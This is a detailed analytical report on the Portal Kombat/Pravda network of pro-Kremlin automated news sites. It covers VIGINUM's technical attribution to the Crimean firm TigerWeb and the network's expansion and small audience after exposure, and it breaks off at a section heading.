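# VIGINUM's 2024 exposure of the Portal Kombat pro-Kremlin website network

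## The February 2024 report and the 193 sites it identified

On 12 February 2024 the French government published *Portal Kombat* (2024), a technical report by VIGINUM, the state service that monitors foreign interference online. The report describes a network of 193 websites that looked like local or national news portals. The sites produced no original content and automatically copied material from Russian state media and pro-Russian channels on the messaging app Telegram at all hours. VIGINUM studied them between September and December 2023. It named the whole network Portal Kombat after the offensive information strategy it found the network had used from February 2022. Five of the sites had "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their addresses and catered to readers in Europe and the United States. This international part is now usually called the Pravda network, but it has no connection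 with the Russian newspaper Pravda.

The foreign ministers of France, Germany and Poland denounced the network the same day. The second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), published by 14 February, named TigerWeb, a web company in Crimea, as the builder and administrator of the sites.

### What VIGINUM may do

France created VIGINUM by a decree of 13 July 2021 and placed it under the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN). It had 56 people at the end of 2024, according to its activity report for that year (VIGINUM, 2025). Its main task is to detect foreign digital interference and describe how it works. It also assists the bodies that oversee national elections, but its missions do not include blocking websites.

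"Foreign digital interference" is a legal category. VIGINUM's founding decree, as quoted in a French National Assembly hearing record, applies it to operations that involve a foreign state or foreign non-state entity and aim to spread certain claims online in an artificial or automated, massive and deliberate way. The claims must be manifestly inaccurate or misleading, and liable to harm the fundamental interests of the nation. The foreign actor can be a private company, and its involvement may be direct or indirect. This matters here because VIGINUM can apply the label without proving that a government gave an order.

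Nicolas Roche, the head of the SGDSN, told deputies on 25 March 2026 that in practice the essential criteria are artificial amplification and the gravity of the harm, and that the test of content is not a major one. According to his testimony in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 40* (2026), VIGINUM looks less at what an operation publishes than at how the operation spreads it. He explained that operators hide behind increasingly elaborate set-ups, which take technical skill to uncover, and that a democracy would not accept a state service that ruled on what is true.

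The law also limits what VIGINUM may collect. A second decree, issued in December 2021, let it gather personal data automatically, but only from public content on platforms with more than five million monthly visitors in France. VIGINUM lists 16 such platforms, including Telegram. It could not collect data from closed groups or private messages, and it had to delete what it gathered within four months. An ethics committee of eight outsiders receives its analyses. In February 2026 the government merged the two decrees, dropped the five-million threshold and allowed longer storage because, Roche explained, some operations begin on smaller platforms. Paquette (2026), in *Ingérences étrangères*, reported in June that Sébastien Lecornu's government would give the service more resources before the 2027 presidential election.

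The Portal Kombat investigation relied mostly on domain registrations, server addresses and web page code, all of which are publicly available.

### From one site to 193

VIGINUM started with pravda-fr[.]com (the brackets keep the address from working as a link) and found four more sites with nearly the same name, for German, Polish, Spanish and English readers. All five had the same layout, sections, outgoing links and HTML code. The registration records are stronger evidence of a link, because the French, English, Spanish and Polish addresses were all registered in the same second, at 10:22:27 on 24 June 2023. The German address was registered earlier, on 22 February 2023, but the site published its first article only on 23 June.

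VIGINUM had come across nearly identical sites in earlier work. They were for Russian speakers in Ukraine, and most had an address that joined a town's name to "-news.ru". In the place for a large logo, their code had the text "ZOV", three letters that Russian forces had painted on their vehicles during the 2022 invasion. VIGINUM counted 41 sites whose code contained this text.

The "-news.ru" and "pravda" sites also had the same favicon, the small icon that a browser shows on a tab. A shared favicon is a useful lead because investigators can search for it. Software can convert an image file into a short number, called a hash, which for practical purposes is the same only when the files are identical. Some search engines index internet servers by this number, so an investigator who has one site's icon can search for every other server that uses it.

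VIGINUM also examined the sites' servers, which computers find by IP address, a number in four parts. The 41 "-news.ru" sites used only three addresses, all beginning with 178.21.15. VIGINUM then looked for what it called the real IP address of the "pravda" sites, since a website can sit behind an intermediary and show outsiders only the intermediary's address. It guessed that the real address began with the same three numbers, so it tried 255 possible endings, requesting the front page of pravda-fr[.]com from each address. A server that does not host a site normally returns an error or some other page. The address ending in 85 returned the right page, and the other four "pravda" sites were at the same address.

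All of these addresses belong to one autonomous system, a block of the internet run by the Russian registrar and hosting company Reg.ru. VIGINUM concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that the two groups of sites shared one infrastructure.

Each match is weak evidence by itself, because Reg.ru hosts many unrelated customers and anybody can copy an icon or buy a page template. Together, the matches are hard to explain as coincidence. A person who runs dozens of sites saves work by reusing one template, one icon file and a handful of servers, but strangers have no reason to make all the same choices, let alone register addresses in the same second. The evidence for a common administrator is therefore good, but it does not identify who pays the administrator or decides what to publish.

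Vrabie (2026) later used the same approach in *La loc KOMANDA*, an article for the Romanian outlet Public Record, to tie two sites from 2025 to the network through shared technical traces and server addresses in the same infrastructure.

VIGINUM identified the largest group last, using the server addresses of the "pravda" sites to find 147 more portals for places in Russia and Ukraine. It explains this step more briefly than the others. At least nine server addresses returned an identical ETag, a label that lets a browser check whether a file has changed since its last visit. Much server software generates this label from the file's size and the time of its last change, so the match suggests that the servers held copies of the same file. VIGINUM claims this link for only some of the 147 portals. For the rest, it says more cautiously that their common design, sections and outgoing links suggest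 a common administrator.

The registration times in VIGINUM's annex are strong evidence that many of the sites were not set up as independent local newspapers. On 2 December 2013 somebody registered 25 addresses for Russian cities in four minutes and ten seconds, from Barnaul to Yaroslavl, in alphabetical order of their Russian or English names with few exceptions. On 29 November 2018 another 30 followed in two runs that together took less than six minutes. In the second part of the report, VIGINUM treats these bursts as signs of automation. The dates for Ukrainian sites are less certain, because VIGINUM could not recover the registration history of many of them and estimated from archived pages and social media accounts that they appeared in April and May 2013. The annex lists 29 of them with the same time, midnight on 11 May.

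### Local news, occupied towns, Western readers

The 147 portals, which VIGINUM calls the "historical" sites, date back to March 2013. According to the annex, 53 of them had Ukrainian addresses ending in ".ua", and the other 94 covered places in Russia and in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. By the time of the report, 27 were inactive, all but one of them Ukrainian.

Much of what the Russian sites published was harmless. Sites for places such as Belgorod and Kamchatka carried local sports results, festival news and announcements from local institutions. Because the sites copied state media and popular bloggers, they also carried praise for the "special military operation", the Kremlin's term for the war in Ukraine. VIGINUM also found hundreds of items, perhaps thousands on some sites, that flattered the security services, especially the FSB. Apolitical news far outnumbered these items.

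The "-news.ru" sites were registered on four dates in 2022, largely by region. On 3 April, somebody registered 16 addresses within two seconds, mainly for big regional centres, including Kyiv, Kharkiv, Odesa and Kherson. Sixteen more followed on 18 April, many for smaller places in the east and south. These included Russian-occupied Melitopol and Berdiansk, besieged Mariupol, and Kramatorsk, which Ukraine still held. One site was registered on 26 April for Tiraspol, the capital of Transnistria, a breakaway strip of Moldova. It also covered Dubăsari, a town of about 28,000 people. The last eight, registered on 17 December, were for western Ukraine, including Lviv, Ternopil and Uzhhorod. Donetsk and Luhansk had two portals each.

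Some of the news on these sites was innocuous too, but VIGINUM judged that most of it served to stir up resentment of the Ukrainian authorities among local Russian populations and to report on the fighting. The sites had a section for "military correspondents".

A site's address alone does not show which group it belongs to. In November 2022, five "-news.ru" addresses appeared for Russian cities such as Norilsk and Surgut. VIGINUM counts them as historical because they cover Russia and have the older design. Two more historical sites followed in July 2023, so the network was still adding local sites while it expanded abroad.

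VIGINUM writes that the network changed "the day after" Russia invaded Ukraine, targeting first occupied territories and later Western countries. The invasion began on 24 February 2022, but the first "-news.ru" domains were registered 38 days later, so the registrations support only a change within weeks. The existing portals may well have changed their tone at once, but the first part of the report has no dated comparison of articles from before and after the invasion to show this. The English phrase may also be an over-literal translation of the French *au lendemain de*, which often means only "in the wake of".

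The five "pravda" sites covered the war for readers in France, Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Poland, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, all of which supported Ukraine. VIGINUM looked most closely at the French site, where each article named its source at the foot of the page. State media supplied a large part of the material, and the rest came largely from French-language Telegram channels, some of them tiny. One channel, about the decline of the dollar, dated from April 2023 and had 474 subscribers. The articles on Ukraine praised the invasion and described the country's leaders as corrupt, incompetent or Nazi. Others expressed distrust of NATO, the UN and the EU of the sort that circulates among French conspiracy theorists. In the summer of 2023, after the coups in Niger and Gabon, the site also published a good deal about the French presence in Africa. The sites wrote nothing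 themselves, so their only editorial work was choosing sources, and VIGINUM took the choice of such obscure channels for each country as proof of deliberate targeting.

### Copying around the clock

The sites copied texts from social media accounts (mostly on Telegram), Russian news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, and the official websites of local institutions. A program translated the agency reports for the "pravda" sites, not always well. The French version of one TASS story called Catherine Colonna, then the French foreign minister, "La Colonne" (the column). The mistake shows that the text was translated from Russian, because the Russian spelling of her name is also the Russian word for "column". On VK, a Russian social network, some videos for French and German users still had Cyrillic titles.

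VIGINUM reads these slips as a hint that the administrator was Russian or at least spoke Russian. The hint is modest, because anyone who ran TASS stories through the same software would have got the same column. The Cyrillic titles are slightly stronger evidence, since someone who could not read them would have had more reason to notice them.

The Telegram channels of the "pravda" sites posted day and night. Between July and mid-September 2023, the French channel posted at every hour of the day, but never more than nine times in one hour. It posted less at night, with an average of 149 posts over the whole period for each hour between 1 and 6 a.m., compared with 506 for each of the other hours. The English channel slowed only slightly at night, with 593 compared with 684, and it also stayed within nine posts an hour, except on two occasions when it reached ten. Such a regular limit suggests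 that it was set in a program.

The volume was larger on the websites. On 24 June 2023, the German site published 1,687 articles while the other four stayed empty, which VIGINUM interprets as a trial run. The most articles one site published in a day was 1,734, on the English site in August. Between 23 June and 19 September, the five sites published 152,464 articles, an average of about 1,700 a day, or one every 50 seconds.

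### Very few readers

The five "pravda" sites drew little traffic despite this output. VIGINUM cited estimates for November 2023 from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic: 55,000 visits for the Spanish site, 36,700 for the English, 34,400 for the German, 17,600 for the Polish and 10,700 for the French. The total is 154,400 and the average about 31,000. If the sites kept up their summer pace of publication, they put out some 51,000 articles that month, or roughly one for every three visits. This ratio is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the publication rate and the visit counts come from different periods and Similarweb's numbers are themselves estimates. Euronews' *French agency uncovers pro-Russian propaganda network* repeated the average of 31,000 without making clear that it covers only the "pravda" sites. VIGINUM's report gave no visit counts for the other 188 sites.

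The network also had little reach on social media. Its French Telegram channel had 119 subscribers on 26 December 2023, and posts there and on VK drew almost no reaction, and sometimes none.

Search engines were more promising for the operators. When VIGINUM tried broad queries such as "France Ukraine", the French site did not appear among the first results. It did better with long-tail queries, unusual strings of words that few people type and few pages match. On 20 October 2023, two weeks into the war in Gaza, pravda-fr[.]com was the top Google result for "leader palestine syndicate". VIGINUM attributes this to search engine optimisation. Volume presumably helped too, since a site that publishes hundreds of articles a day will eventually have a page for almost any odd combination of words in the news.

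A page with few visitors can also reach more readers if someone cites it, and VIGINUM found one example. On 22 December 2023, an article about Operation Prosperity Guardian, the American-led naval mission in the Red Sea, appeared on the French Wikipedia. The next day, a user added two references to pravda-fr[.]com. Both cited pages were copies of posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, so a reader who checked the footnotes would have seen what looked like a news site instead of the original Telegram posts. VIGINUM did not link the user to the network, and a single edit does not show how much influence the network had.

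VIGINUM nonetheless concluded that the network "constitutes foreign digital interference", based on its technical features, methods and purpose. It did not go through the legal criteria one by one. The network clearly meets the criterion of artificial mass distribution, and almost as clearly that of misleading content. The law also covers potential harm, which matters here because a French site with some 350 visits a day had done little damage to the fundamental interests of the nation by the end of 2023. The first part of the report documents Russian servers, Russian sources and traces of Russian in the translations, but it does not name the foreign actor.

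## How the sites were traced to the Crimean company TigerWeb

In the second part of its report, VIGINUM named TigerWeb, a company based in Simferopol, the capital of Crimea, and founded by the web developer Yevgeny Shevchenko. The evidence that TigerWeb built and maintained sites in the network is strong, and later investigators added to it. VIGINUM also suspected that TigerWeb was working for a client, but the evidence for this is much weaker, and VIGINUM did not claim to know who the client was.

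### Footers, an email address and a stray link

VIGINUM looked up old copies of the "historical" sites in the Internet Archive. Some had TigerWeb's logo next to the Russian words for "development and technical support" in the footer, where web agencies often put their name. The earliest example was from 2016.

The footer is the best evidence in the second report. It mentions technical support, which is ongoing work, so it is evidence about who administered the sites as well as who designed them. It is hard to see why someone would have framed an obscure Crimean agency in 2016, eight years before the French report, although anybody can paste another company's logo into a page. VIGINUM does not say how many of the 147 historical sites had the logo.

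Older copies of the sites, from 2014 on, had a Gmail address in the footer, topnewsua7@gmail[.]com. VIGINUM cites one page for Kyiv and one for Novosibirsk, in Russia, so portals for both countries listed the same contact. The name also fits the network, because the web addresses of 18 Ukrainian sites in VIGINUM's first annex began with "topnews". VIGINUM writes that the Gmail address belonged to Shevchenko but does not explain how it knows. Its footnotes at that point cite only a tax number and TigerWeb's entry in a business directory.

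TigerWeb's own website provided further evidence. Its section on website development listed cities in Russia and Ukraine, and the entry for Luhansk linked to a page at tigerweb[.]ru/services/web/lugansk-news[.]ru. That address ends with the domain of one of the "-news.ru" sites of 2022. It appears to be a mistake, because TigerWeb's list of projects included clients in catering, sports, medicine and transport but no news portals. A single link for one city is weak evidence, but it is the only thing in the second report that connects TigerWeb by name with the 2022 sites, since the footers and the email address come from the historical sites.

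By 2024 the logo had disappeared from the news portals and a generic email address had replaced the Gmail one, but the logo was still on the pages of TigerWeb's commercial clients. VIGINUM suggests that the company may have wanted to hide its news work and who paid for it. That is possible, but some of the historical sites also ran articles advertising TigerWeb's services, which a company intent on secrecy would have removed.

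VIGINUM found no TigerWeb logo or address on the five "pravda" sites, so it linked them to the company indirectly. The footers connect TigerWeb to the historical portals, and the shared infrastructure described in the first part of the report connects those portals to the "pravda" sites. The attribution of the "pravda" sites to TigerWeb was therefore no stronger than the link between the two groups of sites.

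### Registrations ten seconds apart

The registration times help show how many sites the evidence from the footers and the email address covers. VIGINUM's first annex shows that the 25 addresses of 2 December 2013 were registered at intervals of ten or eleven seconds, which the second report loosely describes as "less than three-minute intervals". The 30 addresses of 29 November 2018 were registered in a run of 11 and, 24 minutes later, a run of 19. Within each run, the intervals were ten to fifteen seconds, most often eleven.

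The addresses were registered at too steady a pace for someone to have typed them in by hand. Either a program submitted them one by one, or a customer placed a bulk order and the registrar's system processed it. The similar pace in 2013 and 2018 could mean that the same person used the same method twice. It could also just be how fast a registrar processed bulk orders, in which case other customers' orders would show a similar pace.

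Evidence about who registered one site in a batch also applies to the rest, though the registration times alone do not identify the buyer. The Novosibirsk site, which had Shevchenko's address in its footer in March 2014, was the tenth of the 25 web addresses in the December 2013 batch. Whoever registered it almost certainly registered the other 24. VIGINUM gives no such example for the 30 sites of November 2018, so it links them to TigerWeb by their design and servers.

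The sites' Facebook pages were also managed together. The pages for the network's older sites in Russia all stopped posting on 17 March 2020, and each ended with the same shared post from the page of crimea-news[.]com, which invited readers to an Instagram event the next day celebrating Crimea's "reunification with Russia". VIGINUM found that Shevchenko's personal VK account followed crimea-news and no other account in the network. The only posts from the network on his Facebook account came from the same site. Together with the Gmail address, this suggests that crimea-news was close to his own project, though he may have had a local's interest in Crimean news.

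### Advertising codes and server records

A year later, the Finnish company CheckFirst and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, tested the attribution with other records and published the results in DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025).

The researchers' strongest evidence was a shared code from Google AdSense, a service that places advertisements on websites and uses these codes to identify which account holder to pay. They found the same code on TigerWeb's website and on 14 news sites for cities in Russia and Ukraine, four of which published in Ukrainian. The code links the sites to TigerWeb more firmly than a logo does, because a stranger who copied it would have sent the advertising income to TigerWeb.

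Server records from 2015 show TigerWeb's website at the same IP address as uanews.crimea[.]ua and portals for Saratov, Krasnoyarsk, Sochi and Ufa. Unrelated small websites often share an address, so this alone would be weak evidence. But the annex lists all four city portals in the December 2013 batch, which also includes the Novosibirsk site with Shevchenko's email address. Two more sites in that batch, for Vladivostok and Yaroslavl, shared an account on Google Analytics, which counts a website's visitors. DFRLab also found that the footer of the Vladimir site named TigerWeb in 2018. That site was one of ten registered in April of that year, which extended the evidence to a batch for which VIGINUM had given no example.

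For the "pravda" sites, the important evidence was an internal API identical to the one used by the "-news" sites. The pages use this interface to request articles from the system that stores them. DFRLab's researchers found that both groups of sites sent requests to the same endpoint with the same parameters, and concluded that the developers had used one standard framework for both. This supports the weakest step in VIGINUM's argument, the one from the local portals to the international sites. It would count for less if the API came with a ready-made product, and DFRLab does not say whether TigerWeb wrote it. That is a reasonable doubt because the researchers also found that dnr-news[.]ru, a site for occupied Donetsk, used ColorMag, a page design developed by another company, ThemeGrill.

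The domain dnr-news[.]ru may have had a different owner in 2015. The researchers first observed it that year and saw it return in 2022 with the new design. VIGINUM's annex gives 3 April 2022 as its registration date, so the earlier registration may have lapsed.

The researchers also ran a script across the IP address ranges of Reg.ru, the network's hosting company, and collected the security certificates that servers present to browsers. Four had names ending in tigerweb[.]ru. All four were at addresses beginning with 176.99, whereas VIGINUM had found the "pravda" and "-news.ru" sites at addresses beginning with 178.21.15. The certificates show that TigerWeb used the same hosting company as the network, as many others do, but not the same machines, so they are the weakest of the technical findings.

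VIGINUM dates TigerWeb's founding to 2015, while DFRLab says it started as an agency in 2013 and registered as a company only in 2019. TigerWeb's company number, listed in the sanctions database OpenSanctions, supports the 2019 registration date because it begins with 119, and the second and third digits of a Russian company number stand for the year. The year 2015 could refer to an earlier legal form, such as a sole trader's business, but neither organization says so. The first portals date from before the company's registration, and the evidence for that period points to Shevchenko personally. DFRLab traces his work on news aggregators to 2011, when he described a site called Crimea News on his blog.

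### The Ukrainian report of August 2026

In August 2026, Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a state body, and the investigation company Molfar Intelligence released a joint analysis of TigerWeb. They described the link between TigerWeb, Shevchenko and the network's infrastructure as confirmed, according to LB.ua's *ЦПД* (2026). They also said TigerWeb's current work covers more than 150 sites, which automatically publish in over 80 languages.

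The footers and email addresses VIGINUM used came from the 2010s, and most of DFRLab's server records were nearly as old. The Ukrainian analysis adds the claim that TigerWeb was still maintaining the sites in 2026. The European Union had sanctioned the company and its founder a year earlier, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). The figure of 150 covers both the Pravda network and the ZOV network, as the "-news.ru" sites are now called. Early in 2026 the Center had counted 68 websites in the ZOV network alone, according to Ukrinform's *CCD uncovers Russian ZOV propaganda network aimed at influencing Ukrainians* (2026). If the two counts used the same definition, somewhat under half of the sites were aimed at Ukrainians.

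Kyrylo Viktorov's 24 Канал column *Не тільки фейки* (2026) links the sites to TigerWeb using archived pages and contact details from VIGINUM, and codes, software and server records from DFRLab and CheckFirst. It summarizes the existing case well but does not test it independently, so it is unclear whether it strengthens the attribution.

### Whether TigerWeb has a client

VIGINUM said it could "confirm the involvement of a Russian actor", meaning TigerWeb and its directors, in the creation of the network. That was enough for the legal category of foreign digital interference. VIGINUM wrote that the operator's identity was unknown and hypothesized that TigerWeb "could be serving as a service provider" for that operator. The European Union later went further, describing TigerWeb in its sanctions list as the company that "operates" Portal Kombat.

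VIGINUM suspects there was a client partly because of Shevchenko's career. He said on Facebook that he worked from March 2015 to March 2016 at Krymtechnologii, an IT enterprise under the information ministry of Russian-occupied Crimea. It built websites for the regional government and a portal called "Crimean Spring", which glorified the annexation. VIGINUM writes that Shevchenko "potentially" helped design the portal, and it considers his job there a key to understanding the network. In 2020 he came second in the Crimean round of a national competition for web developers, behind a Krymtechnologii employee, and the information minister presented the prizes.

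All this makes it likely that Shevchenko knew people in the regional government, but so would many web developers in a place where the government is a large customer. The job cannot explain how the network began, because he was already running news portals in 2013, when Crimea was still under Ukrainian control. VIGINUM's evidence about his brother Denis, whom TigerWeb's website presented as its boss and founder, is weaker still. Denis had played as a goalkeeper for a team in the Crimean Football Union, and TigerWeb built the Crimean Football Federation's website in 2016. A small company may well win a contract through such a connection, but that isn't evidence of who ordered the news sites.

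DFRLab found that in 2021 TigerWeb built a website for a Crimean property valuation business. The following year, the Russian occupation government in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region appointed that business to value real estate and rents. DFRLab also found that the VK page of crimea-news had a mark showing that it was on the Russian media regulator's register. These findings suggest that TigerWeb was on good terms with the authorities, but they are not evidence that the authorities paid for the news portals.

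A link to Inforos would be important because the United States says that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, runs that older network of news portals. VIGINUM compared Portal Kombat with three published studies of Inforos, one by the research group EU DisinfoLab and two by the association OpenFacto. It reports "numerous technical links", but the similarities it describes are the importance of Crimea to both networks, some shared content and a similar timetable. None of these is a shared server, account or piece of code. VIGINUM acknowledges that it could not formally establish a direct link.

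The shared content came from Mikhail Gamandiy-Egorov, a former journalist for the French service of Sputnik, the Russian state outlet. He was one of the two main writers for Observateur Continental, a French-language site linked to Inforos. The "pravda" sites used his Telegram channel, which had 1,200 subscribers, as a source, and the French one also picked up two of his articles about Africa from an Inforos page. But the "pravda" sites drew on many such channels, and a writer on Russia and Africa with a French audience was an obvious choice, so an editor could have added his channel without contacting Inforos.

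The similar timing of the two networks' growth is more intriguing. OpenFacto had found that Inforos suddenly stopped expanding at the end of 2013 and created only about 20 sites before the beginning of 2019. VIGINUM counted 11 new Portal Kombat sites between the end of 2013 and the end of November 2018, and then 51 in less than two months. If one client had ordered both networks, a single budget or change of plan could explain both pauses.

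VIGINUM also has a more ordinary explanation for the pause in Portal Kombat, which is that Shevchenko went to work for Krymtechnologii and then officially set up TigerWeb. That would make the match with Inforos a coincidence and weaken the case for a common client. But it does not fit well either, because the job lasted about a year and the pause lasted more than four, until ten sites appeared within about two minutes in April 2018. Both networks may also have responded to the same events without any contact between them, such as the pro-European protests that began in Ukraine in late 2013, which VIGINUM mentions as background to the December batch. But all 25 addresses in that batch were for Russian cities, so the protests are a doubtful reason for it.

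VIGINUM found another possible connection on X. From 12 October 2023, 304 automated accounts shared links to "pravda" articles in French, English and German. The accounts belonged to RRN, also known as Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that imitates Western news sites and that France had denounced in June 2023. They shared only six different articles, although the sites had published more than 150,000 by mid-September. RRN's operators may have had an arrangement with TigerWeb, or they may have taken a few suitable articles from a public website without one.

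One of the six articles was based on an earlier staged video. On 31 August 2023, a YouTube channel created that day published a video of supposed French "patriots" gathered in front of the Eiffel Tower to support Vladimir Putin. The video had fewer than 800 views, but several French-language Telegram channels reposted it, and pravda-fr[.]com copied one of their posts. VIGINUM saw a resemblance to an operation in which the organisers staged anti-Ukrainian rallies in European capitals and spread the pictures online. The investigative group Dossier Center had attributed that operation to an unspecified Russian intelligence service. Even if an intelligence service did make the French video, no one had to instruct the website's operators to spread it, because the site copied such channels automatically. Anyone who could get a video onto one of those channels could probably get it onto pravda-fr[.]com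 too.

TigerWeb may also have started the network as its own business. The shared AdSense code suggests that at least some of the local portals carried advertising and that the income went to TigerWeb. Portals that automatically copy local news cost little to run and could earn something even with modest traffic. Advertising income explains the "pravda" sites less well, because the French one had too few visitors to earn much. Whoever launched sites for foreign readers in 2023 must have had another reason, whether a contract, the hope of one, or support for the war.

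DFRLab found one trace of a paying customer, a review of TigerWeb posted in the name of crimea-news[.]com on Rating of Runet, a Russian website that ranks web agencies. The reviewer claimed to have ordered a news aggregator for Crimea and called the team "pleasant to talk to". If the review is genuine, someone outside TigerWeb commissioned the site that seems to have been closest to Shevchenko. But DFRLab also writes that TigerWeb launched crimea-news in 2013, so Shevchenko or a colleague may have written the review to advertise the agency. Neither VIGINUM nor DFRLab includes a reply from Shevchenko or the company.

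## The network's growth and reach after it was exposed

VIGINUM's report did not slow the network down. Just over five weeks after the French government published it, the operators began launching "pravda" sites for most of the EU countries that did not yet have one.

### New countries and new addresses

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, describes this first wave in *Russian disinformation network “Pravda” grew bigger in the EU* (2024). Some of its members noticed new sites in Greek, Italian, Bulgarian, Danish and Dutch in April 2024, and EDMO then sent a questionnaire to the others. It found that the operators had activated sites for 19 more EU countries, from Portugal to Estonia, between 20 and 26 March. That week they also added sites for Norway, Moldova, Bosnia, Albania, North Macedonia, the Central African Republic, Niger, Taiwan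 and Japan. The Pravda sites now covered the whole EU, because readers in Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg and Malta, which had no sites of their own, could use the German, French, Dutch or English ones.

EDMO suspected that the operators were preparing for the European Parliament elections of June 2024, partly because of the domain registration periods. Nearly all the "pravda" domains were registered for one year, which covered the elections. The exception was pravda-de[.]com, registered from February 2023 to February 2025. A one-year registration would have expired before the vote.

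This is weak evidence. Registrars sell domains by the year, and one year is the shortest term and a very common one. Any domain bought for a year between mid-June 2023 and the elections would have covered them by default. The German exception also has an ordinary explanation. A public registration record normally gives the creation date and current expiry date, but not the original term. EDMO was writing in April 2024, two months after the first year of pravda-de[.]com had ended, so a one-year registration renewed once would have looked the same as a two-year registration. Such a renewal would have fallen due ten days after VIGINUM's report. It would suggest that the operators meant to carry on, or had left automatic renewal switched on, but would not show whether they had the elections in mind.

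The launch dates are better evidence. Sites for 19 EU countries appeared in one week, about eleven weeks before those countries voted in the European Parliament elections, which at least suggests a connection. However, the network also had sites for Niger and Japan, which were not part of the elections.

DFRLab and CheckFirst traced the network's later growth through registration and server records. On 26 April 2024, somebody registered four domains for Moldova, Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia. These countries already had "pravda" sites from the month before, but the new ones were in Russian, probably for the Russian-speaking minorities. Russian-language sites for Armenia and Georgia followed at the end of July. On 3 August, DFRLab saw 21 new domains for Ukrainian cities, all on one server whose IP address began with 178.21.15. VIGINUM had published that IP range in February, so the operators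 either had not read the report closely or did not mind being found.

By September 2024, the network was also targeting four countries in the Western Balkans, according to *Operacija 'Portal kombat' na Balkanu* (2024), a Radio Free Europe investigation by Miloš Katić and Mirjana Jevtović.

In the autumn, the operators moved the international sites to one domain, news-pravda[.]com, and redirected the older addresses to it. Each edition now had a subdomain, a prefix such as the "md" in md.news-pravda[.]com. A domain's owner can create subdomains without registering or paying for them, so adding a country became even cheaper. Investigators also lost a useful kind of evidence, because a subdomain has no registration time of its own.

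DFRLab at first counted 63 subdomains for 49 countries. Another 28 appeared between 3 December 2024 and 8 January 2025. They included editions in Catalan, Basque and Welsh, one for Maori speakers in New Zealand and more than a dozen for African countries. By early 2025 the network had 140 subdomains for more than 83 countries and regions.

DFRLab connects several of these launches with elections. The Georgian site launched before the October 2024 parliamentary election, and an American subdomain appeared on 4 November, the day before the presidential election. But one day is very little time to influence a vote, and a network adding countries this quickly would have launched some sites near elections by chance. The timing is therefore weaker evidence of a connection than it appears.

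The Ukrainian branch also grew. VIGINUM had found 41 ZOV websites, and Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation counted 68 in early 2026, according to Ukrinform. The Center also counted 40 Telegram channels and 40 VK pages. They covered 23 regions and 17 large cities. The 21 addresses of August 2024 would explain most of the increase in websites, if the Center included them.

### About 18,000 articles a day

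CheckFirst rebuilt its archive of the Pravda network in the autumn of 2026. According to *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026), on 28 October it contained 15,046,455 articles from 88 websites in 47 languages, going back to June 2023. About 6.8 million were from 2025, or 18,600 a day. Another 5.2 million were from the first 301 days of 2026, or about 17,300 a day, and the average for the last month was around 18,000. The network therefore publishes about ten times as much as the five "pravda" sites did in the summer of 2023, but its output has been roughly level since 2025. The busiest day was 15 May 2025, with 28,497 articles.

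The network's daily output grew because it added sites. In 2023, the five sites each published an average of about 340 articles a day. The later total of 18,000 a day was spread over 88 sites, or about 205 each. The English-language hub is the largest, with 2.4 million articles in total, and the Spanish, French, German and American editions have between 0.8 and 1.1 million each.

Comparing totals from different years would exaggerate the network's recent growth. CheckFirst's dataset grew from 7 million to 15 million articles because the company searched every site's archives and recovered material that its earlier collection had missed. The new data also cast doubt on an older estimate of 3.6 million articles for 2024 alone. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual language model, repeats that figure and cites the American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation.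 Subtracting the articles from 2025 and 2026 from CheckFirst's total leaves only about 3 million for June 2023 to December 2024. CheckFirst removed possible duplicates, which may explain some of the difference.

The number of "sites" varies even more between sources. VIGINUM's 193 included the local portals for Russia and Ukraine, while CheckFirst's 88 appear to be only the international editions. Adding the 68 ZOV sites to those 88 gives 156, which fits the "more than 150" that Ukrainian investigators reported for both networks in August 2026.

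Researchers also differ in whether they count addresses or editions. Recorded Future's *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* (2025) lists three "pravda" addresses for Moldova, one of them defunct, so Moldova could count as one, two or three sites. This probably explains part of the gap between DFRLab's 140 subdomains and CheckFirst's 88 websites, though CheckFirst does not say how the two relate. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 150 sites in March 2025 and "nearly 300 active sites" in May 2026. NewsGuard may have included local portals that CheckFirst leaves out. A difference between two sources' counts is not evidence that the network grew or shrank.

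### Few direct readers

In the spring of 2024, EDMO's member organizations judged that the new sites had very little impact, and almost none in some countries. This was the opinion of local fact-checkers, not a measurement, but they were well placed to notice if a story from the network was spreading in their country. EDMO suggested that the operation might be weak or, without offering evidence, that it might be a "dummy" meant to test how governments would react.

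Recorded Future, a company that studies cyber threats, later published traffic estimates from Similarweb. In April 2025, news-pravda[.]com received about 365,500 visits, more than twice the combined total for the five original sites in November 2023. Output had grown far more than traffic. The network published about 567,000 articles in an average month of 2025, so there were more articles than visits if the estimate covers all the subdomains, which Recorded Future considers possible.

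The Moldovan edition had hardly any audience. It had published over 151,000 articles by the time of Recorded Future's report, but received an estimated 86 visits in April 2025, five months before a parliamentary election that several Russian operations were trying to influence. Its Telegram channel had 19 subscribers. The visit estimate excludes the second Moldovan web address, and Similarweb's estimates are unreliable for such small sites, but the audience would still be small even if the estimate were far too low.

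Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* reports an average of only 955 unique visitors a month for pravda-en[.]com, while VIGINUM had cited 36,700 visits to that site for November 2023. Visitors and visits are different measures, but the move to news-pravda[.]com probably explains much of the drop, because the old address had become a redirect. The move does not affect the article's social media figures, which come from the American Sunlight Project's February 2025 finding that 67 of the network's Telegram channels had 43 subscribers on average, and its X accounts 23 followers.

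### Links on Wikipedia, X and other websites

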